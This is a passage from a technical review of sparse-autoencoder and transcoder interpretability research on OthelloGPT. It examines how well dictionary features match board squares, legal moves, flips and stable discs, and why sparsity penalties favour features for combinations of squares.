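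The choice of score may also partly explain why Huben's matches peaked at earlier layers than probe accuracy did. When Karvonen trained autoencoders on every layer and measured reconstruction, the results followed the same trend as probe accuracy. This would make sense if the later layers still contained the whole board but the autoencoders divided it into combinations of squares instead of single squares. The comparison is rough because he chose the settings for layer 6 and reused them for the other layers.

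### Do both scores come from one dictionary?

The 0.52 and the 0.95 are each the best score any autoencoder achieved, but Karvonen and colleagues do not say whether the same autoencoder achieved both. They report that both scores peak among autoencoders that preserve the model's predictions well with few active features.

The contrast holds either way, because no autoencoder on the trained model had a coverage above 0.52. The one that scored 0.95 on reconstruction therefore recovered almost the whole board with a coverage of 0.52 or less. Its exact coverage is unclear.

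Cao and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Among eight dictionaries with similar numbers of active features, the best scored 0.938 on reconstruction, but coverage in their wider sweep of dictionaries peaked at about 0.5.

### Whether coverage can exceed 0.667

Cao and colleagues say in an appendix that the coverage-scoring code released by Karvonen and colleagues leaves out the 64 statements about empty squares but still divides the total by 192, the number of statements with those included. A dictionary with a perfect feature for each of the other 128 statements would then score 128/192, or 0.667. Cao and colleagues kept the uncorrected values so that readers could compare them with the earlier results.

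This does not match the formula in the 2024 paper, which divides by the number of properties (128 for Othello), so perfect features would score 1. If the code follows the formula, the best autoencoder's average F1 is 0.52. If the code instead divides by 192, as Cao and colleagues describe, the average for the 128 properties is $0.52 \times 192/128 = 0.78$.

The probes' coverage of 0.99 is little evidence of how the code averages the scores of autoencoder features, so it doesn't rule out a ceiling of 0.667. The probes may not have been scored the same way. A probe has a dedicated classifier for every square, so there is no best feature to search for, and a plain F1 would be enough. The chess results suggest that a plain F1 was used. An appendix gives a single probe F1 of 0.98 for the position of the pieces, and the main table lists 0.98 for the chess probes under both coverage and reconstruction.

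Two comparisons make the larger divisor, 192, more likely. The first is with a sweep by Cao and colleagues, who ran the same evaluation suite on several hundred dictionaries, including some that Karvonen and colleagues had released. Coverage in that sweep peaked near 0.5. If the 2024 figure of 0.52 came from dividing by 128, the same dictionary should score only about 0.35 when the divisor is 192. A peak near 0.5 fits better if both groups divided by 192. This isn't proof, because the sweep also included newer dictionaries that may have been better.

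The other comparison is with a feature that always fires. The average board after moves 1 to 59 has 34 discs, including the four starting discs, so the 128 properties each hold about 27% of the time on average. By the formula above, a feature that always fires would have an average F1 of at most 0.42, or 0.28 after division by 192. The autoencoders on the random model scored 0.27. If the divisor were 128, the best of them would have done clearly worse than a single feature that always fires. That is possible, because an autoencoder need not have such a feature, but one would expect a score this close to 0.28 if the divisor were 192 and the features held little information about the board.

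The divisor changes what the main result means. Features that show only whether each square is occupied would give an average F1 of about 0.67. An average of 0.52 could therefore come from a dictionary in which no single feature tracks the colour of a disc, while an average of 0.78 would require at least some features to carry information about colour on their own.

Even the higher figure would be consistent with Huben's low count. An on/off feature with precision and recall of 0.78, for a property that holds 27% of the time, has an AUROC of about 0.85 and would miss his threshold of 0.9. The two counts also include different properties, since coverage leaves out statements about empty squares, the only kind that Huben matched at layer 6.

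The ceiling depends on Cao and colleagues' description of the code, and they do not say whether that version of the code produced the 2024 table. Recomputing coverage from the released dictionaries with a divisor of 128 would settle the question. A list of the best F1 for each of the 128 properties would be more useful, since an average of 0.78 could mean that most squares have a fairly good feature or that some have an excellent one and others have none. Karvonen points out that nobody knows what coverage a faithful autoencoder should reach. If the model stores combinations of squares, a faithful autoencoder may score well below 1 whatever the divisor.

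## What the features respond to instead

Even after Huben moved to an earlier layer, only 33 of his autoencoder's features matched the state of a square. The other features were also active, and researchers have since described features that respond to lines of discs, legal moves, flips, stable discs and squares not yet played.

The evidence for these descriptions varies a lot. The easiest way to describe a feature is to find what the boards with its highest activations have in common. This doesn't show what weaker activations mean, or how often the same pattern occurs while the feature stays at zero. To check both, researchers have to score the description on a representative sample of all positions. Even a good score only shows a correlation. To test whether the model uses a feature, they have to change its activation and see whether the predicted moves change as the description implies.

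### Lines of discs

Huben's best example was a feature that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe but classified squares badly. Its activations fell into two separate clusters, which did not correspond to mine, theirs or empty. On the boards where it was most active, f2 to f6 were all white. It was also active, but more weakly, when e2 to e6 were all white.

The two lines share no squares, so the weaker activation can't come from a feature that only counts white discs on f2 to f6. The feature's direction may partly overlap with the model's representation of the neighbouring column. Boards with a white line on the e-file may also often have white discs on the f-file.

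Like other combination features, this one would match any single square poorly. If it fired in 5% of the positions where f4 is white and in no others, its AUROC for f4 would be only about 0.53.

Huben inferred the pattern from the top examples. He did not measure how often the feature fires without the line, or how often the line occurs without the feature firing. It is also unclear whether the feature responds to white discs as such. The model represents colours relative to the player to move, so a feature for a line of "theirs" would look like a feature for white if Black was to move in all the top examples.

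### Legal moves and empty squares

Legal moves are the most obvious thing for a feature to represent, because the model's only task is to predict them. Othello has only 60 squares to play on, so a dictionary of 1,024 features has room for one legality feature per square. Huben found many features that seemed to classify legal moves well. But a legal square is always empty, so a feature that detects only whether a square is empty can look like a legality feature.

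Suppose that d3 is empty in 50 of 100 positions and legal in 40 of those 50. A feature that fires whenever d3 is empty will fire in all 40 legal positions and in 10 of the 60 others. For an on/off feature, the AUROC is the average of two shares: the positive cases where it fires and the negative cases where it stays off. Here that gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{40}{40} + \frac{50}{60}\right) \approx 0.92.$$

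The feature passes Huben's threshold of 0.9 for legality, although it does not encode whether a disc on d3 would flank anything. If d3 were legal in only 10 of the 50 positions, the feature would score 0.78. The problem is therefore worst for squares that are usually legal when they are empty.

Huben plotted the activations of his apparent legality features and found that several were really empty-square features. Scoring each feature only on positions where its square is empty would separate the two, because a pure empty-square feature fires in all of these positions and scores 0.5. Huben did not report this score, so we don't know how many of his features tracked legality itself.

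As a group, the features retain some information about legality. Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. In the residual stream, this measure separated illegal from legal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68. They also applied it to the feature activations of eight types of autoencoder. Several did better than the residual stream, and the best reached about 0.75. But the measure combines all 8,192 features and concerns the move just played, so it doesn't identify a feature for any particular legal move.

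### Moves, flips and squares, layer by layer

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge et al., 2024) found examples of every type of feature that earlier researchers had found with probes. Its Othello model was smaller, with 6 layers and 128 dimensions, and reached 99.5% accuracy.

He and colleagues also trained their dictionaries in a different place, on the outputs of the two parts of a transformer layer that add to the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier moves, and the MLP, a small network, then processes the result at the current move. They trained a separate dictionary of 1,024 features on each output, so the features show what each part adds. The table lists their findings. In their notation, letters stand for rows and numbers for columns.

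| Where in the model | What the features respond to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The latest move, sometimes with the disc it flips | The latest move is a-4 and flips the disc above it |
| Second to fifth layers | The state of a square | e-2 holds the player's own disc |
| Attention in the last layer | An empty square | c-3 is empty |
| MLP in the last layer | A legal move | b-3 is legal |

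To label a feature, He and colleagues took the 2,048 boards, out of 1.2 million, that activated it most. They counted how often each square was the latest move, a legal move, empty or newly flipped, and tallied the discs on it. For one first-layer feature, the latest move was on the same square in all 2,048 boards. The counts also help with Huben's problem, because if a feature only detected that b-3 was empty, some of its 2,048 boards would probably be ones where b-3 was an illegal move. The legal-move features also directly raise the model's score for the corresponding move.

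These examples are numerous, but they are still only the ones that activate each feature most strongly. A feature that fires in 5% of positions would be active on 60,000 of the 1.2 million boards, and the counts would cover only the top 3.4% of those. He et al. don't report precision or recall. They also don't say how many squares have a feature of their own, so their finding every type of feature is compatible with Huben's low count. About 75% of the features in each dictionary were dead, which they attribute to poorly chosen training settings.

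The flip features help to explain why so few features match a square. In the example position, White's last move flipped e5, which is now "theirs". A feature for "e5 has just flipped" would have perfect precision for "e5 is theirs" but low recall, because it would not fire on later moves even if e5 stayed white. Probes can detect flips too. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) notes that Nanda and colleagues had already trained a linear probe to tell flipped discs from the rest.

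He and colleagues traced how the model computes one of these flips. A feature in the second layer's MLP fires after a black disc has turned white. The three features that contribute most to it come from the first attention layer, and each retrieves one of three consecutive moves on neighbouring squares in a line. The outer two discs are white and the middle one is black. The MLP combines the three inputs like a logical "and", which is the flanking rule for a single disc.

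In the third attention layer, this flip feature contributes to a larger feature that represents six neighbouring squares, three with white discs and three with black. Two other features supply the rest of the pattern from the previous two moves. On a randomly chosen input, this combination feature was the most active in its dictionary, even though He and colleagues also found features for single squares in that part of the model.

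He and colleagues calculated the contributions by treating the non-linear steps of the network as constants. They checked this method by removing the earlier features one at a time and comparing the five most important contributors under each method. For 180 MLP features, the average overlap was 0.68, roughly equivalent to sharing four of the five. The tracing applies only to particular inputs. The three main contributors account for a small part of the six-square feature's activation, though He and colleagues say that most of the others have the same or nearly the same meaning. They did not test whether changing any of these features would change the predicted moves.

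### Stable discs

A disc is stable if it cannot flip for the rest of the game. A disc in a corner is always stable, and human players value stable discs because they can't lose them. Du and colleagues reported features for stability, mostly in the second to fourth layers. They scored every feature against stability labels for 104,000 positions, so the evidence doesn't depend on top-activating examples, but the labels are faulty.

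They labelled a disc as stable if it was in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or surrounded by eight stable discs. The edge rule ignores colour. Suppose Black has a disc on a1, White has one on b1, and c1 is empty. The rule labels b1 as stable because it is next to a corner disc, but b1 flips if Black plays c1.

Under this rule, an edge disc counts as stable whenever an unbroken row of discs connects it to a filled corner. A feature that only detects a filled corner would therefore score well on the corner and less well on squares further along the edge. One feature in the second layer fits this pattern, with an AUROC of 0.95 for stability in a corner and 0.91, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86 and 0.85 for the next five squares along the edge. Another feature's AUROC declines in the same way from a different corner.

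Two other features had an AUROC above 0.8 for 24 and 26 squares respectively. The best-scoring squares were on the edge, which has only 28 squares. A feature that becomes more active late in the game could produce this result, because corners and edges fill up over time. Du and colleagues did not compare the features with the move number or the number of filled corners. They acknowledge that the apparent stability may be a mixture of simpler edge and corner features, partly because the results differed between their two random seeds. This explanation seems more likely, since predicting the next legal move depends on a disc's current colour and not on whether it could flip later.

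Du and colleagues also claim, from a comparison of two sets of heatmaps, that autoencoders give more robust and more disentangled features than linear probes. The autoencoder heatmaps show how often each square appears among the best features. The probe heatmaps show, for each square, how many of the model's neurons have weights that point in a similar direction to the probe. The autoencoder heatmaps have a clearer pattern of edges and centre, but the probe heatmaps don't measure what the probe can read. Du and colleagues did not measure disentanglement. They also did not train a probe for stability, so the comparison doesn't show that autoencoders are better than probes at finding stability.

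### A rule for every feature

These researchers described selected features or scored them against one kind of label. In the master's thesis *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) tried to find a rule for nearly every active feature in twelve dictionaries. The model plays on a 6×6 board and has 6 layers and 128 dimensions. In positions with $k$ legal moves, an average of 99.62% of the model's $k$ most likely moves were legal. Linear probes classified up to 98.0% of squares correctly.

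Six of the dictionaries are sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and six are transcoders. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP, computes a sparse code from it and uses the code to rebuild the MLP's output, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes. In Zhang's version, with $x$ as the input and $\hat{y}$ as the rebuilt output,

$$f(x) = \text{JumpReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{y} = W_d f(x) + b_d.$$

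A transcoder's formulas are similar to an autoencoder's, but it has to produce the MLP's output instead of copying its own input. Its features therefore represent what the MLP adds to the residual stream, while an autoencoder's features represent what the stream contains. Zhang used 8,192 features in each type of dictionary and applied the JumpReLU function in both, which sets a feature's activation to zero when it is below that feature's learned threshold.

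The training goal was also different from that of the earlier autoencoders:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_0$$

The first term of the loss is the error in the game model's predictions when it runs with the dictionary in place. The second penalises the number of active features, using an approximation for the missing gradient. All twelve dictionaries kept the model's accuracy within 0.33 percentage points of the original. But the loss does not compare the reconstruction with the original activations, so a dictionary can leave out or rearrange anything that doesn't affect the prediction of the next move. Zhang therefore goes too far in concluding that if a feature has no clear description, the reason must be the model's own representation and not poor training.

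To describe the features, Zhang adapted a method that Singh and colleagues had used on individual neurons. A decision tree predicts whether a feature is active from a series of yes/no questions about the position. The questions come from about 700 hand-written conditions, which cover the discs on each square, the discs just flipped, the latest moves, the direction of flips, and summaries such as the number of discs or legal moves. Zhang allowed up to ten questions in a row and kept the shallowest tree with an F1 of at least 0.99, or the best tree if none reached that.

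The F1 here measures how well a rule predicts a feature, while coverage measures how well a feature predicts a square. For a rule with a single condition, the two are equivalent, because swapping the predictor and the target only exchanges precision and recall. A longer rule can score 0.99 for a feature that depends on many squares, so a high F1 doesn't mean the feature matches a board-state property.

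| Layer | Autoencoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 | Transcoder features analysed | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 617 | 35.8% | 50% | 258 | 58.1% | 85% |
| 1 | 714 | 28.2% | 61% | 444 | 16.7% | 76% |
| 2 | 663 | 20.7% | 64% | 647 | 10.4% | 68% |
| 3 | 351 | 15.4% | 64% | 896 | 4.9% | 49% |
| 4 | 460 | 10.2% | 59% | 542 | 4.1% | 58% |
| 5 | 4,108 | 6.8% | 43% | 2,938 | 1.8% | 71% |

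The share of features with a nearly perfect rule falls with each layer. The share above 0.90 does not, and for the autoencoders it is highest in the middle of the model. Many later features therefore still follow a rule approximately, but the rules are long. At layer 4, 74% of the transcoder features that Zhang counts as interpretable need trees five to ten questions deep. Most of the rules at layer 5 are too complicated for a person to understand. One of the simpler features beyond layer 0 detects the end of the game, when there are at least 28 discs on the board and fewer than three legal moves.

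The scores are probably too high for ordinary play, because Zhang sampled equal numbers of positions with the feature on and off, and in real games most features are usually off. At layer 0, about 30 of the autoencoder's 627 living features, or 5%, are active on average. Suppose a tree is right in 99% of the positions where a feature is on and 99% of those where it is off. Its F1 on a balanced sample is 0.99. In 1,000 ordinary positions, a feature that is active 5% of the time is on in 50, and the tree finds 49.5 of these on average. It also wrongly predicts that the feature is on in 9.5 of the other 950, so precision falls to 0.84 and F1 to 0.91.

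Some features with nearly perfect rules also matter little to the model. Zhang removed the least active transcoder features until accuracy fell to about 99.5%. All 150 features with an F1 above 0.99 were among the 291 that remained at layer 0, but only 2 of 53 were among the 800 that remained at layer 5.

### Features without an adequate description

Zhang also tried to describe the remaining features with random forests, more powerful classifiers that each combine the predictions of 100 trees. For 13.1% of the transcoder features and 20.0% of the autoencoder features, neither a single tree nor a forest reached an F1 of 0.9. Zhang concludes that these features are hard to describe mainly because the list of conditions lacks the concepts they represent.

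The figure for the autoencoders may be too low. In the same analysis, both methods exceed 0.9 for 70.3% of autoencoder features, but in the layer-by-layer results a single tree exceeds 0.90 for only 3,441 of 6,913 features (50%). The thesis does not explain the difference. If 50% is right and forests add only the 7.7% that Zhang reports, about 42% of the autoencoder features have no adequate description.

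An incomplete list of conditions could well account for part of this. The list includes the number of legal moves and how they are spread over the board, but the thesis doesn't mention a separate condition for whether each square is a legal move. He and colleagues found last-layer features that track this for individual squares. Without such a condition, a tree has to determine legality from the squares in up to eight directions, which often takes more than ten questions. A feature that tracked one legal move perfectly could therefore end up without a good rule. Adding 32 conditions, one for each playable square, would test this explanation.

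### Move history or empty squares?

The simplest rules in the thesis are about the history of the game. One autoencoder feature at layer 0 is active until someone plays on square 8 (Zhang numbers the squares from 0 to 35), and its rule is "the sequence does not contain position 8". Similar features at layers 2 and 3 track squares 16 and 27. Each of these three rules has a single condition and an F1 of 1.000. A feature at layer 1 is active until someone plays on square 16 or 17.

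Zhang classes these as sequence features, but they are equally good features for empty squares, since a square outside the centre stays empty until someone plays there. The sequence label probably comes from the list of conditions, which has entries for black, white, own and opposing discs but apparently none for empty squares. The shortest rule the tree can use is therefore about the sequence.

These features therefore do match board-state properties, and are the same kind as the nine Huben found at layer 6. Features for the colour of a disc are harder to find. Zhang gives one example, a layer 4 transcoder feature that fires when square 8 holds an opposing disc. Its F1 is 0.959, and Zhang describes such a simple rule as rare at that depth.

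Some features record history that the board alone doesn't show, such as which disc was placed last. At layer 0, one transcoder feature fires when the latest move is on square 32, and another when it is on square 18.

### Changing the features

Zhang then changed the activations of some features to test whether the model uses those features. The table shows the six experiments. "Switching off" a feature means setting its activation to zero.

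| Dictionary and layer | Change | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, 0 | Swap the activations of "latest move is 32" and "latest move is 18" | The move legal only after 18 rises from 0.05% to 14.1% |
| Transcoder, 0 | Switch off "19 not yet played" at one step | Move 19 falls from 40.5% to 21.4% |
| Transcoder, 1 | Switch off a feature with a rule eight questions deep | An illegal move falls from 19.6% to 6.2% |
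| Transcoder, 4 | Switch off nine features related to the opposing disc on square 8 | A move legal only without that disc rises from 0.02% to 7.37% |
| Autoencoder, 2 | Switch off "16 not yet played" | Move 16 falls by over 90% at all 14 steps where it is legal |
| Autoencoder, 4 | Switch off ten features related to the opposing disc on square 20 | Moves legal only without that disc rise from 20.0% to 34.1% |

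The swap gives the clearest result. It made square 17 more likely and reduced the combined probability of the two moves legal only after 32 from 12.7% to 0.2%. Neither feature's description mentions these squares, so the change must have come through the model's later computation of legal moves.

The experiments on squares 16 and 19 show that the model uses those features, but they don't settle what the features mean. If removing a feature makes the model treat the square as filled, the model should stop predicting a move there. But the same would happen if the feature simply raised the probability of that move.

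The last experiment is harder to interpret because, even before any change, the model gave 20% of its probability to moves that should have been illegal, which is surprising for a model this accurate. Switching off an unrelated feature hardly affected the figure, so the rise to 34.1% seems to come from the ten features. In a similar test on square 14, the probability rose from 1.06% to 21.76%.

All six experiments use positions from one 32-move game, and Zhang chose the features and positions individually. The experiments show that the model can rely on these kinds of features, but not how often it does. The change for square 8 had a clear effect at layer 4 but almost none at layers 2 and 3. Other features may have carried the same information at those earlier layers, or later layers may have restored it.

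Zhang switched off nine transcoder features in one case and ten autoencoder features in the other to change how the model treated a single disc at layer 4. With only three of the nine switched off, the probability of the move that depends on square 8 still rose to 5.55%, so a few features had most of the effect. The model uses the state of these squares, but the dictionaries spread it over several features.

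## Why a sparsity penalty can prefer combinations to single squares

Zhang had to switch off nine or ten features to change how the model treated a single disc. The training loss of a sparse autoencoder is a reason to expect this, even if the model stores each square along its own direction. The loss rises with every active feature, and a code with one feature per square needs many active features.

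### How many features a board needs

A dictionary with one feature for each state of each square has 64 of its 192 features active in any given position, so the average feature is active in a third of positions.

An autoencoder can use fewer active features by leaving out the empty squares. The constant vector $b_d$ adds nothing to the penalty, so it can hold the activations for an empty board. Each disc feature then only has to add the difference between a disc and an empty square. This code needs one active feature per disc, which means 5 after the first move, 34 after 30 moves and 64 on a full board. Representing anything else in the residual stream, such as the latest move, requires more active features.

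Huben's L0 of about 122 is high enough for the features to represent either single squares or combinations. The sparsest of Cao and colleagues' eight autoencoders has an L0 of 32.5, slightly below the 34 discs on an average board.

### Five squares in one feature

Let the model represent the states of f2 to f6 along five directions $d_1, \dots, d_5$, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. When all five discs are theirs, this part of the activation vector is the sum of the five directions. Single-square features rebuild it with five activations of 1, so L0 is 5 and the L1 penalty is $5\lambda$. The alternative is one feature with the direction

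$$c = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 + d_5}{\sqrt{5}},$$

which also has length 1, as the decoder requires. An activation of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ rebuilds exactly the same vector. L0 falls to 1 and the L1 penalty to $2.24\lambda$, with no loss of accuracy. In general, $n$ squares cost $n\lambda$ separately and $\sqrt{n}\,\lambda$ together.

The encoder can detect this combination precisely. It adds up how far $x$ points along each of the five directions, subtracts 4 and multiplies by $\sqrt{5}$. The result is $\sqrt{5}$ when all five statements are true and zero or less otherwise. Huben's original autoencoder couldn't do this, because tied weights fix the length of the encoder's row at 1. A tied feature that stayed at zero for four discs would reach only 0.45 for five, a fifth of the required $\sqrt{5}$. To reach $\sqrt{5}$ for complete lines, it would also have to respond to partial ones.

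If the disc on f4 flips, the combination feature switches off and the dictionary needs another feature for the new pattern. Five squares with three states each have $3^5 = 243$ patterns. The table shows the cost of dividing the board into fixed groups of squares and giving every pattern in each group its own feature. (Where 64 doesn't divide evenly, the last group is smaller.)

| Squares per group | Features needed | L0 | Sum of activations (L1) |
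|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 64 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 288 | 32 | 45.3 |
| 3 | 570 | 22 | 37.4 |
| 4 | 1,296 | 16 | 32.0 |
| 5 | 2,997 | 13 | 28.8 |
| 6 | 7,371 | 11 | 26.5 |
| 7 | 19,686 | 10 | 24.8 |

Huben's 1,024 features would be enough for groups of three squares, and the 4,096 and 8,192 features that Karvonen and colleagues used would be enough for groups of five and six, respectively. These codes would work even if the states of different squares were unrelated. If training always found the lowest possible loss, a wide dictionary might contain no single-square features.

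Large combinations are rare, however, and a feature saves nothing while it is off. Compared with single-square features, a combination that occurs in a share $q$ of positions lowers the average penalty by

$$\lambda\,(n - \sqrt{n})\,q.$$

If all patterns were equally common, a pattern of two squares would occur in one position in 9, and a feature for it would lower the average penalty by $0.065\lambda$. A pattern of five would occur in one position in 243, and its feature would lower the average penalty by only $0.011\lambda$. When features are scarce, it is therefore better to use them for pairs. A feature for a rare pattern also gets few training examples. A pattern of five becomes worth a feature if it is much more common than chance. If it occurred in 5% of positions, its feature would lower the average penalty by $0.14\lambda$.

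Adding a few combination features to a dictionary of single-square ones is also hard. The single-square features would have to switch off whenever the combination fires, or the reconstruction would count those squares twice. With two squares, the encoder can do this by subtracting the other square's direction from each single-square feature's input. With three or more, no weighted sum followed by a ReLU gives the right activation in every case, so some error remains.

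### Two versions of the argument

In the discussion of Huben's post, Bloom argued that the L1 penalty favours combinations. The argument doesn't depend on what the games are like. For example, instead of a feature for "e5 is theirs", Bloom expected one feature for "e5 is theirs and e4 is mine" and another for "e5 is theirs and e4 is not mine". The saving from this is the one the table gives for groups of two squares.

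Bloom drew two predictions from it. The autoencoder's features should fire less often than the properties the probes detect, and a few features together should classify a square well, because A is true exactly when one of the two combination features fires. He suggested testing the second prediction with sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to a handful of features. If the dictionary has split A in two, a probe with two features should be almost perfect, while the best single feature misses many cases. If the information is spread over dozens of overlapping features, accuracy should rise slowly as the probe uses more of them.

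Nobody seems to have published this test on an Othello dictionary. The closest result is the board reconstruction score of 0.95, but every labelled feature can contribute to that score, so it doesn't measure whether a square takes two features or fifty. Neither test could show where the combinations come from, since both would give the same result if the model stored combinations itself.

The other version depends on the games. A commenter who had discussed the problem with Logan Riggs, one of Huben's co-authors on an early paper about sparse autoencoders, suggested that the autoencoder was using an even sparser pattern in the data. If long runs of one colour are common, coding each run as a whole may incur a smaller sparsity penalty than coding its discs separately. Othello tends to create such runs because every capture leaves an unbroken line of the mover's colour, so the rules of the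 game raise $q$ for lines in the formula above.

The commenter expected that changing the training method might then make little difference, but that changing the training data might make a large one. The frequency of runs can't be the only factor, because Huben found more matches at layer 3 than at layer 6 with the same kind of games. Nobody appears to have tested the prediction about data. One test would be to train an autoencoder only on positions with few long runs, such as those from the first dozen moves, and see whether more squares get their own feature.

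The two versions also predict different combinations. Bloom's argument applies to any two squares, while the argument from runs applies to neighbours in a line. The known examples, such as Huben's feature for f2 to f6, mostly involve neighbouring squares. This favours the argument from runs, but only weakly, because people notice a line of discs much more easily than a pair of unrelated squares.

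### Combinations in toy data and language models

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*) tested the general idea on artificial data with known underlying directions. They built each data vector from a set of directions that occur together, and used a toy model with two hidden dimensions. Even when the choices of direction were uncorrelated, the autoencoder learned vectors at 45 degrees, halfway between the underlying directions. One reader commented on the post that this was a success, since the autoencoder had found the vectors that occurred in its input. The reply was that it is a failure if the goal is to recover the underlying directions. The same disagreement applies to Othello, where lines of discs do occur in the data.

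*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of dictionary size with coloured shapes. Representing three colours and three shapes separately takes six features, two of which are active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each coloured shape, so that only one is active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary even if colour and shape are independent.

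Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in the language model GPT-2 Small. They took an autoencoder with 49,152 features and trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 features, on the directions of the first one's features. The second autoencoder used about four of its features to rebuild each direction and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, another language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of small autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2.

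Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features. But nobody knows which directions GPT-2 uses, so the model may have a separate direction for Einstein that happens to overlap with other directions. An Othello dictionary would allow a stricter test, because researchers could compare the parts of its line features with the probe directions for single squares.

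The effect of width is less simple in Othello than in the example with coloured shapes. Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with 8,192 features had better coverage than those with 4,096. Coverage should fall if wider dictionaries only replace single squares with combinations, so they may also pick up squares that narrower ones miss. In GPT-2, Leask and colleagues found that larger dictionaries contained both entirely new features and combinations of old ones.

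### Absorption and hedging

An autoencoder may learn a feature for a single square that still fails to fire in many of the positions where it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens when one property (the child) can be true only if another (the parent) is. If each property has its own feature, both features have to fire whenever the child is true. The autoencoder can instead add the parent's direction to the child's feature and keep the parent's feature off in those cases. This gives the same reconstruction with one active feature instead of two.

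In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, the parent was true 25% of the time and the child 5%, and the autoencoder learned this arrangement. When the properties were independent, it recovered each one. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, a feature for words starting with S failed to fire on "short" because a feature for the word "short" carried that information instead. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

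The states of two different squares rarely form such a hierarchy, but more specific properties can imply a square's state. For example, "e6 is a legal move" implies "e6 is empty", "e5 has just flipped" implies "e5 is theirs", and "this whole line is theirs" implies that each square in it is theirs. If the model also stores these more specific properties along their own directions, absorption could keep a feature for "e6 is empty" from firing whenever e6 is a legal move. The feature's precision would stay high and its recall would fall, which would lower coverage without lowering board reconstruction. The parent in the toy result is true 25% of the time, which is close to the average for a square's state, so the result carries over in that respect. Researchers could look for absorption in Othello by checking whether a more specific feature tends to fire in the positions that a single-square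 feature misses.

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when a penalty on L0 is strong enough to make an autoencoder drop details altogether. In their set-up, $k$ properties are true at once. They share a common direction, and each also has a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Separate features cost $\lambda k$ and leave no error. One feature for the common direction costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper when

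$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

In toy data where each property was true 30% of the time, trained autoencoders switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. The tests on Pythia-160m, a small language model, examined correlations that the theory predicts but did not measure the threshold. In Othello, the two colours on a square have "occupied" in common, but a disc can't be mine and theirs at once, so $k$ is always 1 and using the common direction never lowers the sparsity penalty. The formula would matter only if many squares shared a direction, and nobody has shown that they do.

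Mixed features can also come from the reconstruction error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with a single feature on two toy properties. One was true 25% of the time, and the other was less likely to be true when the first was. The feature learned the first property's direction minus a little of the second's, because this blend gave a smaller average error than either direction alone. With one feature for each property, the autoencoder recovered both. This gives some hope of recovering "mine" and "theirs" separately, since they exclude each other on any one square.

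Hedging should therefore be a problem mainly for dictionaries that are too small. In Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to existing autoencoders and measured how far the old features shifted towards the new ones. The shift became much smaller as width grew from 128 to 65,536, but never reached zero. Even the smallest Othello dictionary described so far, with 1,024 features, has more than five for every square state. Hedging could still affect it if the model stores many things besides squares, or if most features are dead. If 75% were dead, as in the dictionaries of He and colleagues, only about 256 of the 1,024 would be left.

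### Dense properties and the wrong L0

Researchers usually expect an autoencoder's features to be off most of the time, and a square state that is true in a third of positions is dense by that standard. A short calculation shows how much this matters under an L1 penalty. Consider a property that is true in a share $p$ of inputs and adds a vector of length $a$ when it is. Let $c$ be the activation of its feature, and let $b_d$ hold whatever constant amount of the direction works best. If the loss squares the reconstruction error, as many versions do, the average loss from this property is

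$$p(1-p)(a-c)^2 + \lambda p c,$$

and the activation that minimises it is

$$c = a - \frac{\lambda}{2(1-p)}.$$

The activation shrinks by $0.53\lambda$ if the property is true 5% of the time and by $0.75\lambda$ if it is true a third of the time. The feature disappears when $\lambda$ reaches $2a(1-p)$, which is $1.9a$ for the rarer property and $1.33a$ for the more common one. The feature for a square state therefore disappears at a penalty about 30% lower than the feature for a rare property of the same strength. This happens because the constant vector already reconstructs part of a common property's contribution, which leaves less for the feature to add. The effect is moderate, and a weaker penalty would remove it.

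Toy experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) confirm that autoencoders can recover properties this common. The data had five underlying directions, each active in 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One direction was correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. With an L0 of 1.8, the features for those four each took on part of the fifth, even though training had started from the correct solution.

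A larger experiment had 50 directions, each active in between 5% and 34.5% of inputs, and a correct L0 of 11. With L0 set to 5, the autoencoder learned mixed features with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions. Training therefore moved away from the true directions, and the features for the most common directions were affected most. Setting L0 too high, at 18, did less harm, and many features were still correct.

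In language models the correct L0 is unknown, so the evidence there is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and found that sparse probes on the features worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

For Othello, these results suggest that an L0 below about 34 will produce mixtures, and that the L0 needed is actually higher because the model stores more than discs. Huben's layer 6 autoencoder had an L0 of 122 but still matched very few properties, so either that layer needs even more active features or too low an L0 isn't the main cause. The toy dictionaries also had exactly as many features as underlying directions, which left none over for combinations. The Othello dictionaries, with 1,024 to 8,192 features, have 5 to 43 features per square state, so they could learn combinations even at the correct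 L0.

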